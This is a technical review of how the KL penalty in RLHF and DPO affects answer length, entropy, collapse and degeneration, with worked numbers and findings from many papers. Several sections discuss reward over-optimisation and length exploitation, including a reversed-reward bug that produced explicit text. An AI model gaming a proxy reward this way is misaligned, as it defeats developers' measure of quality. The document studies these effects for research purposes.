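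*APO* (2025) tested reward shape in online training and found no advantage for any shape. It trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics problems with three versions of an alpha-divergence objective and two other algorithms. All five reached similar final rewards, between about 0.6 and 0.7.

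## How the strength of the KL penalty changes the policy and its output length

A weaker KL penalty usually leads to longer answers, although a policy can move far from its reference model without writing more. Comparing results takes some care because papers use "beta" for several parameters and measure KL divergence in different ways.

### What beta and KL refer to

In RLHF, beta sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence from the reference policy, so its effect depends on its size relative to the rewards. Doubling both beta and every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A beta of 0.1 can therefore keep the policy close to the reference with one reward model and let it move far away with another.

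DPO's beta comes from the same objective as the KL penalty coefficient, and Park and colleagues treat the two as one parameter. In the DPO loss, though, beta only multiplies the log ratios to the reference model. If three out of four raters prefer one answer in a pair, the loss for that pair is lowest when the preferred answer's log ratio exceeds the other's by 2.2 at a beta of 0.5, 11 at 0.1 and 22 at 0.05. A smaller beta therefore leads to larger changes in the probabilities of the answers in the data, but the loss does not directly penalise changes to the policy's other answers, whatever the value of beta.

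SimPO's beta only scales the reward and does not penalise divergence at all.

The measured KL divergence depends on beta, but also on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the data. Ziegler and colleagues got quite different values from runs with the same beta. The divergence also grows with answer length because it is summed over tokens.

Researchers differ in which texts they use to measure KL divergence. It is defined over the policy's own answers, but Meng and colleagues measured it on winning answers from held-out data. This measurement can miss drift in the texts that the policy has started to write.

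### How a weak penalty magnifies a small length bias

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how much beta can matter. For two answers to the same prompt, it implies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{long}})}{\pi^*(y_{\text{short}})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{long}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{short}})} + \frac{r(y_{\text{long}}) - r(y_{\text{short}})}{\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward adds 0.01 for every token. If one answer is 100 tokens longer, its reward is higher by 1. The table shows the factor by which this difference multiplies the longer answer's odds. The last column shows how often the optimal policy gives the longer answer if the reference model gives it 1% of the time and the shorter answer the other 99%.

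| Beta | Factor on the odds | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | Almost 100% |

A real model's answers can have many different lengths. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the rest of the reward is unrelated to length. A bias of $c$ per token then raises the average length by $c s^2/\beta$. With a standard deviation of 50 tokens and the same bias of 0.01, the average rises by 25 tokens at a beta of 1 and by 250 at a beta of 0.1. The second figure is only a rough guide, because a rise of five standard deviations is far outside the reference model's normal range. The increase grows with the square of the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation were 10 tokens, the same bias would add only 1 token at a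 beta of 1 and 10 at a beta of 0.1.

Lowering beta magnifies differences in quality in the same way. If the shorter answer is better by 1.5 units of reward and the longer one gets a length bonus of 1, the shorter answer still leads by 0.5, and the factor in its favour grows from 1.6 at a beta of 1 to 148 at a beta of 0.1. A longer but worse answer benefits only when its length bonus exceeds the difference in quality. This is one reason a smaller beta can make a policy's answers both better and longer.

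The calculation also applies to DPO, although DPO has no separate reward with an explicit length term. If 100 extra tokens raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 73%, they are worth one unit of reward in the Bradley-Terry model. The optimal policy for those preferences favours the longer answer by the factors in the table. Training may stop well before reaching that optimum.

### Experiments with different values of beta

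In Park and colleagues' DPO runs on HH and TL;DR, the average answer became longer as beta fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.05, as the formula predicts.

Park and colleagues also tested whether length simply reflected how far the policy had moved. They compared the KL divergence and average length of runs with different betas, some of which had an explicit length penalty, and found only a weak correlation. Longer answers automatically raise the KL divergence, so one would expect some correlation. Since it was weak, much of the difference in divergence between runs probably came from changes other than length. Park and colleagues give a similar explanation, that several factors drive human preferences and length accounts for only part of the divergence.

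KL divergence and answer length were more closely connected in their two-epoch runs on HH, which both used a beta of 0.1. The run with a length penalty ended with less than 40% of the ordinary run's KL divergence and about half its answer length. Halving the length would halve the divergence if the divergence per token stayed the same, so shorter answers could account for most of the reduction.

Online training gives similar evidence, since tripling the KL penalty roughly halved the length of answers in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment.

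Meng and colleagues varied beta in DPO and SimPO on Mistral-Base and measured KL divergence and length-controlled win rate. Raising beta lowered the divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO at the higher values. Smaller betas gave better win rates in this setting, despite the larger divergence.

It may seem odd that SimPO's beta affects the divergence when it penalises none. The explanation lies in how soon training on a pair levels off. If $m$ is the winner's average log probability minus the loser's, and $\gamma$ is the target margin, the size of SimPO's update is proportional to

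$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta m).$$

With a margin of 1.6, a pair that starts at $m = 0$ has an update size of 1.7 at a beta of 2 and 8.3 at a beta of 10. Once $m$ reaches 0.8, the update size is 1.0 at a beta of 2 and 0.02 at a beta of 10. A large beta thus makes training faster at first but ends it sooner, so the policy may move less overall. Beta has the same effect on the DPO loss, except that DPO measures the change from the reference model.

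Meng and colleagues suggest that small betas worked well because the reference model was weak. The fine-tuned Mistral-Base model had a length-controlled win rate of only 8.4% before preference training, and staying close to a model that writes poor answers leaves little room to improve. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best beta for DPO on the same base model, 0.005, fits this explanation. Meng and colleagues also report that a large beta, such as 10, worked better on Llama-3-Instruct, which started at 26.0%. This fits too, but it is only indirect evidence about a KL constraint, because 10 is far outside the range they tried for DPO and so must be SimPO's beta.

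SimPO's divergence stayed fairly small without any KL penalty. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and language models' ability to learn new data without forgetting what they know. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs but warn that, without a constraint, a policy could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### Over-optimisation

Letting the policy drift further from its starting model improves its answers only up to a point. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score on the reward it trains on keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers, who would have been too expensive at that scale. They called this model's score the gold reward and used its labels on pairs of answers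 to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold reward first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the results well:

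$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, so halving $b$ quadruples the KL divergence at which the gold reward starts to fall. In the PPO runs, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, so larger reward models did better because their $b$ was smaller.

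Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty improves this trade-off. With stronger penalties, PPO stopped improving the gold reward at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence did not change. The penalty had much the same effect as ending training early. At equal divergence, it widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards by raising only the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

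If the result holds more generally, beta only determines where the policy falls on the curve. A better reward model changes the curve itself. The same study found that more preference data also helped, but it did not find a simple formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, and comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are good. The best of $M$ random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by an amount that grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log M}$. The KL divergence $K$ imposes a similar limit on how strongly a policy can favour particular answers. Up to a constant factor, the achievable gain in true reward is therefore

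$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The useful amount of divergence then grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the claim about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They did not train a policy, but chose among or reweighted up to 8,192 answers from a fixed model. This keeps the KL divergence below about 9, whereas PPO can go much further. In their reweighting experiment, beta multiplies the reward, so a larger beta means a weaker penalty, the reverse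 of the usual convention.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

### Over-optimisation in direct alignment algorithms

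Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model to exploit, but they show the same rise and fall in quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, using seven values of beta for each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the data set. For all three losses, this win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

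With small betas, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the single pass through the data, after which the divergence kept growing and the win rate fell. The smallest model reached high divergences and its win rate started to fall almost at once. IPO was less prone to this decline and ended with less divergence than the other losses at the same beta. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

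To find the peak, a developer has to evaluate the policy's answers at several points during training, because in these experiments neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward correlated much with the win rate among models of the same size.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest why small betas cause more trouble. One can read a DPO policy as assigning a value to each possible next step in an answer. The value of a partial answer is then a kind of average over its continuations, $\beta \log \sum \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{q/\beta}$, where $q$ is the value of each continuation. As beta shrinks, this average moves towards the highest value. Suppose three continuations are equally likely under the reference model and each has a true value of 1, but the policy's implicit reward overrates one of them at 2. The partial answer's value is then 1.45 at a beta of 1 and 1.89 at a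 beta of 0.1. With a small beta, a single overrated continuation outside the data can therefore receive a lot of probability. This explanation of the results is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly.

Length is only one of the features that a policy can exploit in this way. With a length penalty added to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the decline may even have been steeper. The penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but over part of the KL range the policy did worse than with ordinary DPO.

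### Combining a length penalty with a KL penalty

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) isolate the interaction between length and KL more cleanly, though they study pressure towards shorter text. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, they suspected that pressure to save tokens makes AI-generated text dense and hard to read. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. Most of the sentences had two equally correct forms, one a token longer than the other, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote".

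The researchers trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that scores several answers to each prompt and compares them. A correct sentence earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty for each token. They crossed four length penalties (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 per token) with two KL penalties (0 and 0.04) and ran each combination three times, for 24 runs in total.

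Without a KL penalty, every run with a positive length penalty, even one of 0.01 per token, developed a categorical preference for the shorter form. For the two trained constructions with an optional "that", the policy chose the shorter form more than 98% of the time. With the KL penalty, the preference for shorter forms rose gradually as the length penalty increased.

The formula from the earlier example explains the difference. If two sentences are equally correct and differ by $\Delta$ tokens, a length penalty of $\lambda$ per token shifts the log odds towards the shorter one by $\lambda\Delta/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a one-token difference, a model that originally chose the two sentences equally often would end up choosing the shorter one 56%, 68% or 92% of the time, depending on the length penalty. When $\beta = 0$, the formula has no finite value, and any length penalty keeps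 pushing the policy towards the shorter sentence for as long as training continues.

In the runs with neither penalty, the policy's preference for the shorter form ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed, even though both forms earned the same reward. The KL penalty therefore weakens the effect of a length bias in the reward and also pushes the policy towards the reference model's mixture of forms when the reward favours neither.

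Policies also dropped the optional "that" from phrases that had not been part of training, such as "sure that" and "so that". Clark and colleagues tested four less similar constructions and found a shift in only one, the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house", and only without the KL penalty. The model was small and the task was artificial, with almost nothing left to optimise except length once the sentences were correct. In open-ended chat, differences in quality would often outweigh such a small penalty on length.

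### Limits of beta as a control on length

Raising beta can shorten answers that a biased reward has lengthened, but it also limits every other change that the reward encourages. In Park and colleagues' experiments, length-penalised runs at small betas produced answers of about the same average length as runs at a beta of 0.5, but had higher KL divergences and higher win rates. The improvement in win rate was close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. Since the lengths were similar, GPT-4's bias towards longer answers is unlikely to explain it. For these models, a length penalty was a better way to control length than a strict KL constraint.

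A high beta also preserves the reference model's habits. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the user values the neutral answer one unit of reward more, the optimal policy at a beta of 1 gives it only 23% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a reference model that pads nine answers out of ten. The paper proposes exaggerating the reward, and tripling the difference raises the share of neutral answers to 69%. With only two possible answers, tripling the difference is the same as cutting beta to a third, and it would magnify a length bias in the reward just as much.

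If each round of iterative training uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the reward stays the same, the exponents in the exact solution add up. Three rounds at a given beta then have the same optimal policy as one round at a third of that beta. In the earlier example, the factor in favour of the longer answer at a beta of 1 would grow from 2.7 after one round to 20 after three. A developer who keeps the original model as the reference avoids this compounding but gives up some of the improvement later rounds could bring.

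## Output entropy and degeneration

A weak KL penalty can make a policy's answers less varied as well as longer, and if the policy drifts far enough from the reference model, its text stops making sense. Entropy is the usual measure of variety, but researchers calculate it in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

### How to measure variety

At each position in an answer, the model has a probability distribution $p_t$ over the next token, and this distribution has an entropy of its own:

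$$H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The sum is over the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats. The entropy per token is the average over all positions in the policy's answers.

The entropy over whole answers is the expected sum of these values:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} H(p_t)\Big]$$

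Entropy over whole answers is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with answer length. Suppose a policy generates answers of 100 tokens at 0.5 nats per token, for a total of 50 nats. After preference training, it generates 200 tokens at 0.3 nats each, for a total of 60 nats. The entropy over whole answers has risen even though each token has become more predictable.

Dividing by length removes most of this effect but not all of it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that entropy per token rises as a model writes, in pretrained models of up to 72 billion parameters. On human text, the models' average uncertainty stays flat or falls slightly. The usual explanation is that small errors accumulate and lead the model into unfamiliar contexts. The safest comparison between two policies therefore uses the same positions, such as the first 100 tokens.

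A third measure is the number of distinct sequences of one to five words across a model's answers to different prompts. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) use it in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, with a correction for length because longer texts repeat more of their words. Unlike the entropy for a single prompt, this measure can reveal a policy that uses the same phrases whatever the prompt.

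All three measures describe wording. Ten paraphrases of one argument can have high entropy and many distinct phrases, although they contain a single idea.

### Loops, gibberish and collapse

Degenerate output can have low or high entropy. In a repetition loop, the model keeps writing the same phrase, as models trained with SimPO tended to do without length normalisation. Entropy per token is then very low, because each repetition makes the next one more predictable. Gibberish often comes with high entropy, as the model keeps choosing from many unlikely tokens, but entropy can also be low if the policy has learned to produce one particular string of nonsense.

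When a policy collapses onto a few answers, each answer may read well, and the problem appears only when one compares many of them. A policy can also collapse onto one strategy. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policies, trained with a KL penalty, learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying improved accuracy, with 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the model before training.

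Too little and too much entropy both cause trouble, so judging a model's entropy requires a standard for the right amount. Cao and colleagues call a model calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss on human text, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to that text. By this standard, pretrained models have too much entropy, and larger models are hardly better calibrated than small ones on encyclopaedia articles and stories.

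Instruction-tuned versions of the models had lower entropy, and in the largest ones it was too low. Their log loss also rose. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a loss of diversity, because a model with higher log loss covers less of what people write. Part of the increase may reflect a change of style, since chat models are not tuned to continue a Wikipedia article as its editors would. The comparison also covers everything developers did after pretraining, so it does not isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

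### Entropy at the KL-penalised optimum

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how beta affects entropy in principle. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the optimal policy for several betas, with entropy and KL divergence in nats.

| | A | B | C | Entropy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
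| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Beta 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Beta 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Beta 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Beta 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 0.13 | 1.47 |

As the penalty weakens, entropy first rises and then falls. At a beta of 2 it is higher than the reference model's, because the reward favours answers to which the reference model gave low probability. Entropy falls only once C is clearly more probable than the other answers, and then it falls quickly. If A had the highest reward instead, entropy would fall from the start.

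In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) interprets this solution as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, and the reward is evidence that shifts it. Without the penalty, nothing represents the prior, and the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

### Why entropy cannot replace the reference model

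A developer who only wanted to keep answers varied could drop the reference model and reward entropy directly. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in 2019. They trained a GPT-2 model to continue excerpts from books, with a reward from a classifier that scored how positive the text was. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued quite different excerpts with the same nonsense, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

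They then added an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats. Over a continuation of 24 tokens, this is 1.25 nats per token, equivalent to an even choice between about 3.5 tokens at each position. The output varied more but was still gibberish, made of words such as "instantly", "surprisingly" and "Liam" in changing order. Both policies scored about +8 with the classifier, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

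An entropy bonus favours spreading probability over all strings, whether or not they make sense, and far more strings are nonsense than not. For example, if one good answer has a reward of 1 and a million nonsense strings have a reward of 0, the best policy under an entropy bonus of strength 0.1 weights each string by $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ is its reward. The good answer gets a weight of about 22,000 and the nonsense a combined weight of a million, so the policy produces the good answer only 2% of the time. A KL penalty of the same strength leaves almost no nonsense if the reference model gives all the nonsense together a probability of 0.1%. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the reward made the problem worse because the classifier gave nonsense high scores.

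The penalty for departing from the reference model keeps text fluent, but not necessarily good. In another run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the reward while the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. They describe the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. The policy learned to write sexually explicit text in response to any excerpt, because labellers had instructions to rate such text very low.

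### How offline training departs from the optimum

DPO shares this optimum in theory, but its updates can lead to a different policy. Much of the problem comes from lowering the probability of rejected answers, since that probability must shift to other outputs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect", in which running DPO for too long on answers the policy did not generate makes even the preferred answers less likely. Later work often equates this with likelihood displacement.

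A calculation with four tokens shows how squeezing can arise. A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so a gradient step that lowers one token's log probability raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows a step of size 1, first on an unlikely token and then on a likely one.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Rejected token | Entropy |
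|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected token unlikely, before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| After one step | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| Rejected token likely, before | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| After one step | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.09 |

In the first case, the rejected token's probability falls by less than 0.01, but token A's rises by 0.09, with most of that gain coming from B and C. Repeating the step would concentrate nearly all the probability on A. In the second case, the probability lost by the rejected token is spread across all the other tokens, and entropy rises.

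*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a matching condition in models that take images as well as text. It finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one that the policy already identifies as wrong. DPO gives such pairs a low weight, but the paper argues that it is often not low enough.

The preferred answer's update only partly offsets the squeeze. Where both answers share the same preceding text, DPO raises the preferred token's score and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, and the effects on all other tokens cancel. After the answers diverge, the rejected answer's tokens follow different text from the preferred answer's, so no update to the preferred answer directly offsets the squeeze there.

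Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, report a different outcome, in which the probability of rejected answers drops drastically, DPO loses its ability to improve the preferred ones, and the lost probability spreads to answers that are not in the data.

Their mathematical argument is weak because it relies on the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of each whole answer, and so has the same flaw as Liu, Bai and colleagues' argument about long answers.

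Their experiment is more useful. They trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred answers gained probability at first but later lost it along with the rejected ones, while the two unseen answers gained. The effect was mild when the preferred and rejected answers started out fairly likely, at 0.12 each, and the best answer then reached a probability of about 0.6, with little going to the unseen ones. The effect was stronger when the answers started at 0.02, as text from another model might. Like the four-token example, this suggests training on answers that the policy itself is likely to write.

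Squeezing and dispersion are compatible, because the text to which the policy already assigns the highest probability may itself be absent from the data. However, squeezing lowers entropy by concentrating probability on one answer, while dispersion raises it by spreading probability over many.

### Warning signs during training

Shi and colleagues looked for signs that a training run is about to get worse. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each. Throughout training, they used a reward model to compare the policies' answers with those of other chatbots.

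Giving preferred answers a higher probability did not reliably improve results, and the best policies gave them intermediate probabilities. Policies that gave preferred answers a lower probability produced more varied text across prompts, which seemed to help up to a point, while a higher probability was associated with better recall of facts. Answer length did not correlate significantly with the probability of preferred answers at either model size.

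The researchers then examined the ten most likely tokens at each position. With DPO and IPO, the entropy among these tokens first rose and later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in answer quality. An example with three tokens shows what may be happening. The first token is the one in the preferred answer:

| | Preferred token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
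| Start of training | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

As the preferred token loses probability to the alternatives, the distribution becomes more even and entropy rises. Once one alternative dominates, entropy falls again, but the policy now assigns high probability to a token that the data did not favour. Variety across prompts kept increasing after the turning point, so word counts alone would not have revealed the problem.

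The hinge loss failed differently. Entropy among the top ten tokens kept rising, but their combined probability shrank, so the policy increasingly picked tokens from outside the top ten. This makes text more random and can cause a model to switch languages mid-answer. Falling entropy among the top tokens resembles squeezing, and a drop in their combined probability resembles dispersion, but Shi and colleagues did not test either mechanism.

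They suggest stopping training early when entropy falls below a threshold. A fixed threshold could be hard to choose, because entropy rises before it falls and may still be above its starting value when quality begins to decline. The change from rising to falling entropy seems a better signal. Some tasks, such as giving a random number between 0 and 10, also call for high entropy.

### Does KL-penalised training favour collapse?

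Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse, even in online training, where the penalty applies directly to the policy's own answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice. At a beta of 0.25 in the three-answer example, the policy would choose A less than once in a thousand attempts.

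*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL term only opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If each update treats this divisor as fixed, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0, one third and two thirds, without any penalty.

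When two answers earn equal rewards, maximising average reward gives no reason to prefer any particular mixture of them, so the mixture can depend on chance. This fits Clark and colleagues' runs without either penalty, where the outcome depended on the random seed. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers, whatever the beta. If the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.50 and another 0.05, the first remains ten times as likely. The penalty therefore preserves existing variety in this case but does not encourage the rarer answer.

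*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model whose answers are either valid or invalid and which cannot represent the ideal policy exactly. The objective is then the share of valid answers minus beta times the KL divergence. Suppose the model can learn either a broad policy that gives valid answers 95% of the time, with a divergence of 1, or a narrow one that always gives valid answers, with a divergence of 6.

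| Beta | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.97 |

Below a beta of 0.01, the narrow policy scores higher because its small gain in validity outweighs its larger divergence. The paper concludes that a small beta drives collapse in such cases, and describes this as a qualitative prediction.

The direction of the KL divergence may also matter. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during reinforcement learning and found that raising beta sharply reduced reverse KL, which the penalty uses. Forward KL, which penalises dropped answers far more heavily, fell much more slowly. Citing GX-Chen and colleagues, the paper attributes this to reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few modes, or clusters of likely answers, and says that the policy discarded other useful lines of reasoning. A policy that matched the optimum exactly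 would not lose answers this way, because both directions are zero there. The loss occurs when the policy can only approximate the optimum, or when beta is so small that the optimum itself is narrow.

### Entropy collapse in code reasoning

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured collapse in detail in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. They used GRPO to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on programming problems, with either rewards from test cases or one of four alternatives that need no tests and instead reward the model's confidence in its own tokens. One of these alternatives is the average log probability of the answer, which is SimPO's reward without beta or a losing answer for comparison.

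By step 100, all four confidence rewards had led to collapse. Entropy had fallen from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, the repetition rate had risen at least seventeenfold, and answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. A run with rewards from test cases also had no KL penalty, but its entropy was still 0.92. The confidence rewards were therefore the main cause of collapse, which is unsurprising because they directly reward low entropy.

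Jin and colleagues repeated the confidence runs with a KL penalty of 0.005. The table gives accuracy and average answer length at the end of each run, with the final step where they report it.

| Reward | No penalty | Penalty of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 9.3%, 607 tokens (step 200) | 13.0%, 1,460 tokens (step 80) |
| Low entropy per token | 13.9%, 8,100 tokens (step 160) | 12.7%, 1,038 tokens |
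| Average log probability | 13.9%, 8,000 tokens (step 170) | 14.2%, 1,170 tokens |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 13.3%, 8,180 tokens (step 150) | 14.1%, 1,170 tokens |

Without a penalty, three of the runs ended with answers near the 8,192-token limit and almost no entropy. Jin and colleagues say that the penalty prevented this outcome for two of them. But the penalised runs look much like the unpenalised ones at step 100, which also had short answers and low entropy. With the average log probability as the reward, for example, the penalised run ended with an entropy of 0.145, within the range of the unpenalised runs at step 100. At least one penalised run also had far fewer training steps than the run it was compared with. The results are more consistent with the penalty delaying this outcome than with it preventing it permanently.

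Collapse can be hard to reverse, because GRPO has little to compare when all the answers to a prompt are nearly identical. A model trained on the first reward in the table and switched to test-based rewards at step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, close to the 15.4% from test-based training alone. Switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. Recovery was better after some of the other rewards, and even a late switch from the low-entropy reward reached 14.8%.

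A moderate loss of entropy is not always harmful. Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch of answers instead of one and relaxed GRPO's limit on update size. Entropy fell to 0.66, but accuracy rose to 17.7%, the highest among the test-based runs.

### When a stronger penalty helps

A stronger KL penalty is most useful when the reference model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses models that learn to find paths through a network. The variety of their answers declines continuously without a KL penalty. Adding one keeps the probability of a valid next step from becoming arbitrarily small, so the models can still produce alternative routes, but it lowers training accuracy somewhat. If the reference model is weak, the same penalty limits the changes the policy needs to make.

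A penalty with a small beta preserves variety only among answers with nearly equal rewards. If two answers differ by 1 in reward, the optimal policy multiplies the better one's odds over the other by about 70 billion at a beta of 0.04, and by far more at the 0.005 that Jin and colleagues used. If the reward favours confident text, such a penalty mainly delays collapse. Training for longer would test this, since entropy should level off if the penalty preserves it and keep falling if the penalty only delays collapse.

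Raising beta further may lower accuracy too much. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), GRPO trained on mathematics problems collapsed later with a beta of 0.04 than with a smaller beta, but it was substantially less accurate than the paper's own method, which varies the prompt templates. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the penalty keeping the policy too close to its starting model and restricting exploration.

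Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, show on a small scale how this happens. They taught a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits step by step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few tokens where the model's output had to differ from what it had learned earlier. With the standard KL penalty, the probability of the correct token at these positions often rose and then fell back to where it started.

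The pretrained model was less certain at the critical tokens than elsewhere, so Vassoyan and colleagues weighted the penalty at each position by that model's certainty. They measured certainty as one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, and raised it to a power. With a power of 20, for instance, a certainty of 0.87 leaves 6% of the penalty. The policy then learned the new task much better and kept the correct choices. This approach works only if the pretrained model is uncertain where it is wrong, because the policy would still face almost the full penalty for correcting a confident mistake.

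## Length terms in online reinforcement learning

A policy that trains on its own samples can start writing longer answers even when its reward does not depend on length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in length caused by the reward from those caused by the loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates. Many reasoning models train on mathematics and code with an answer checker, which scores each answer as right or wrong regardless of length. But the loss combines answers of different lengths, and the way it averages over tokens can favour some lengths over others.

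### Length in the reward

A policy trained on a learned reward picks up that reward's dependence on length. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a learned score fell with length even among equally correct answers to the same problem (a correlation of −0.43). The paper tested this score in training at four strengths of length correction. Answers became 35.2% shorter with no correction, and 4.2% shorter, 12.8% longer and 33.6% longer with progressively stronger corrections. The paper treats both the shortening and the lengthening as exploitation of the reward. Full correction may have overshot because longer answers were wrong more often, so removing the whole trend would also remove some of the penalty for mistakes.

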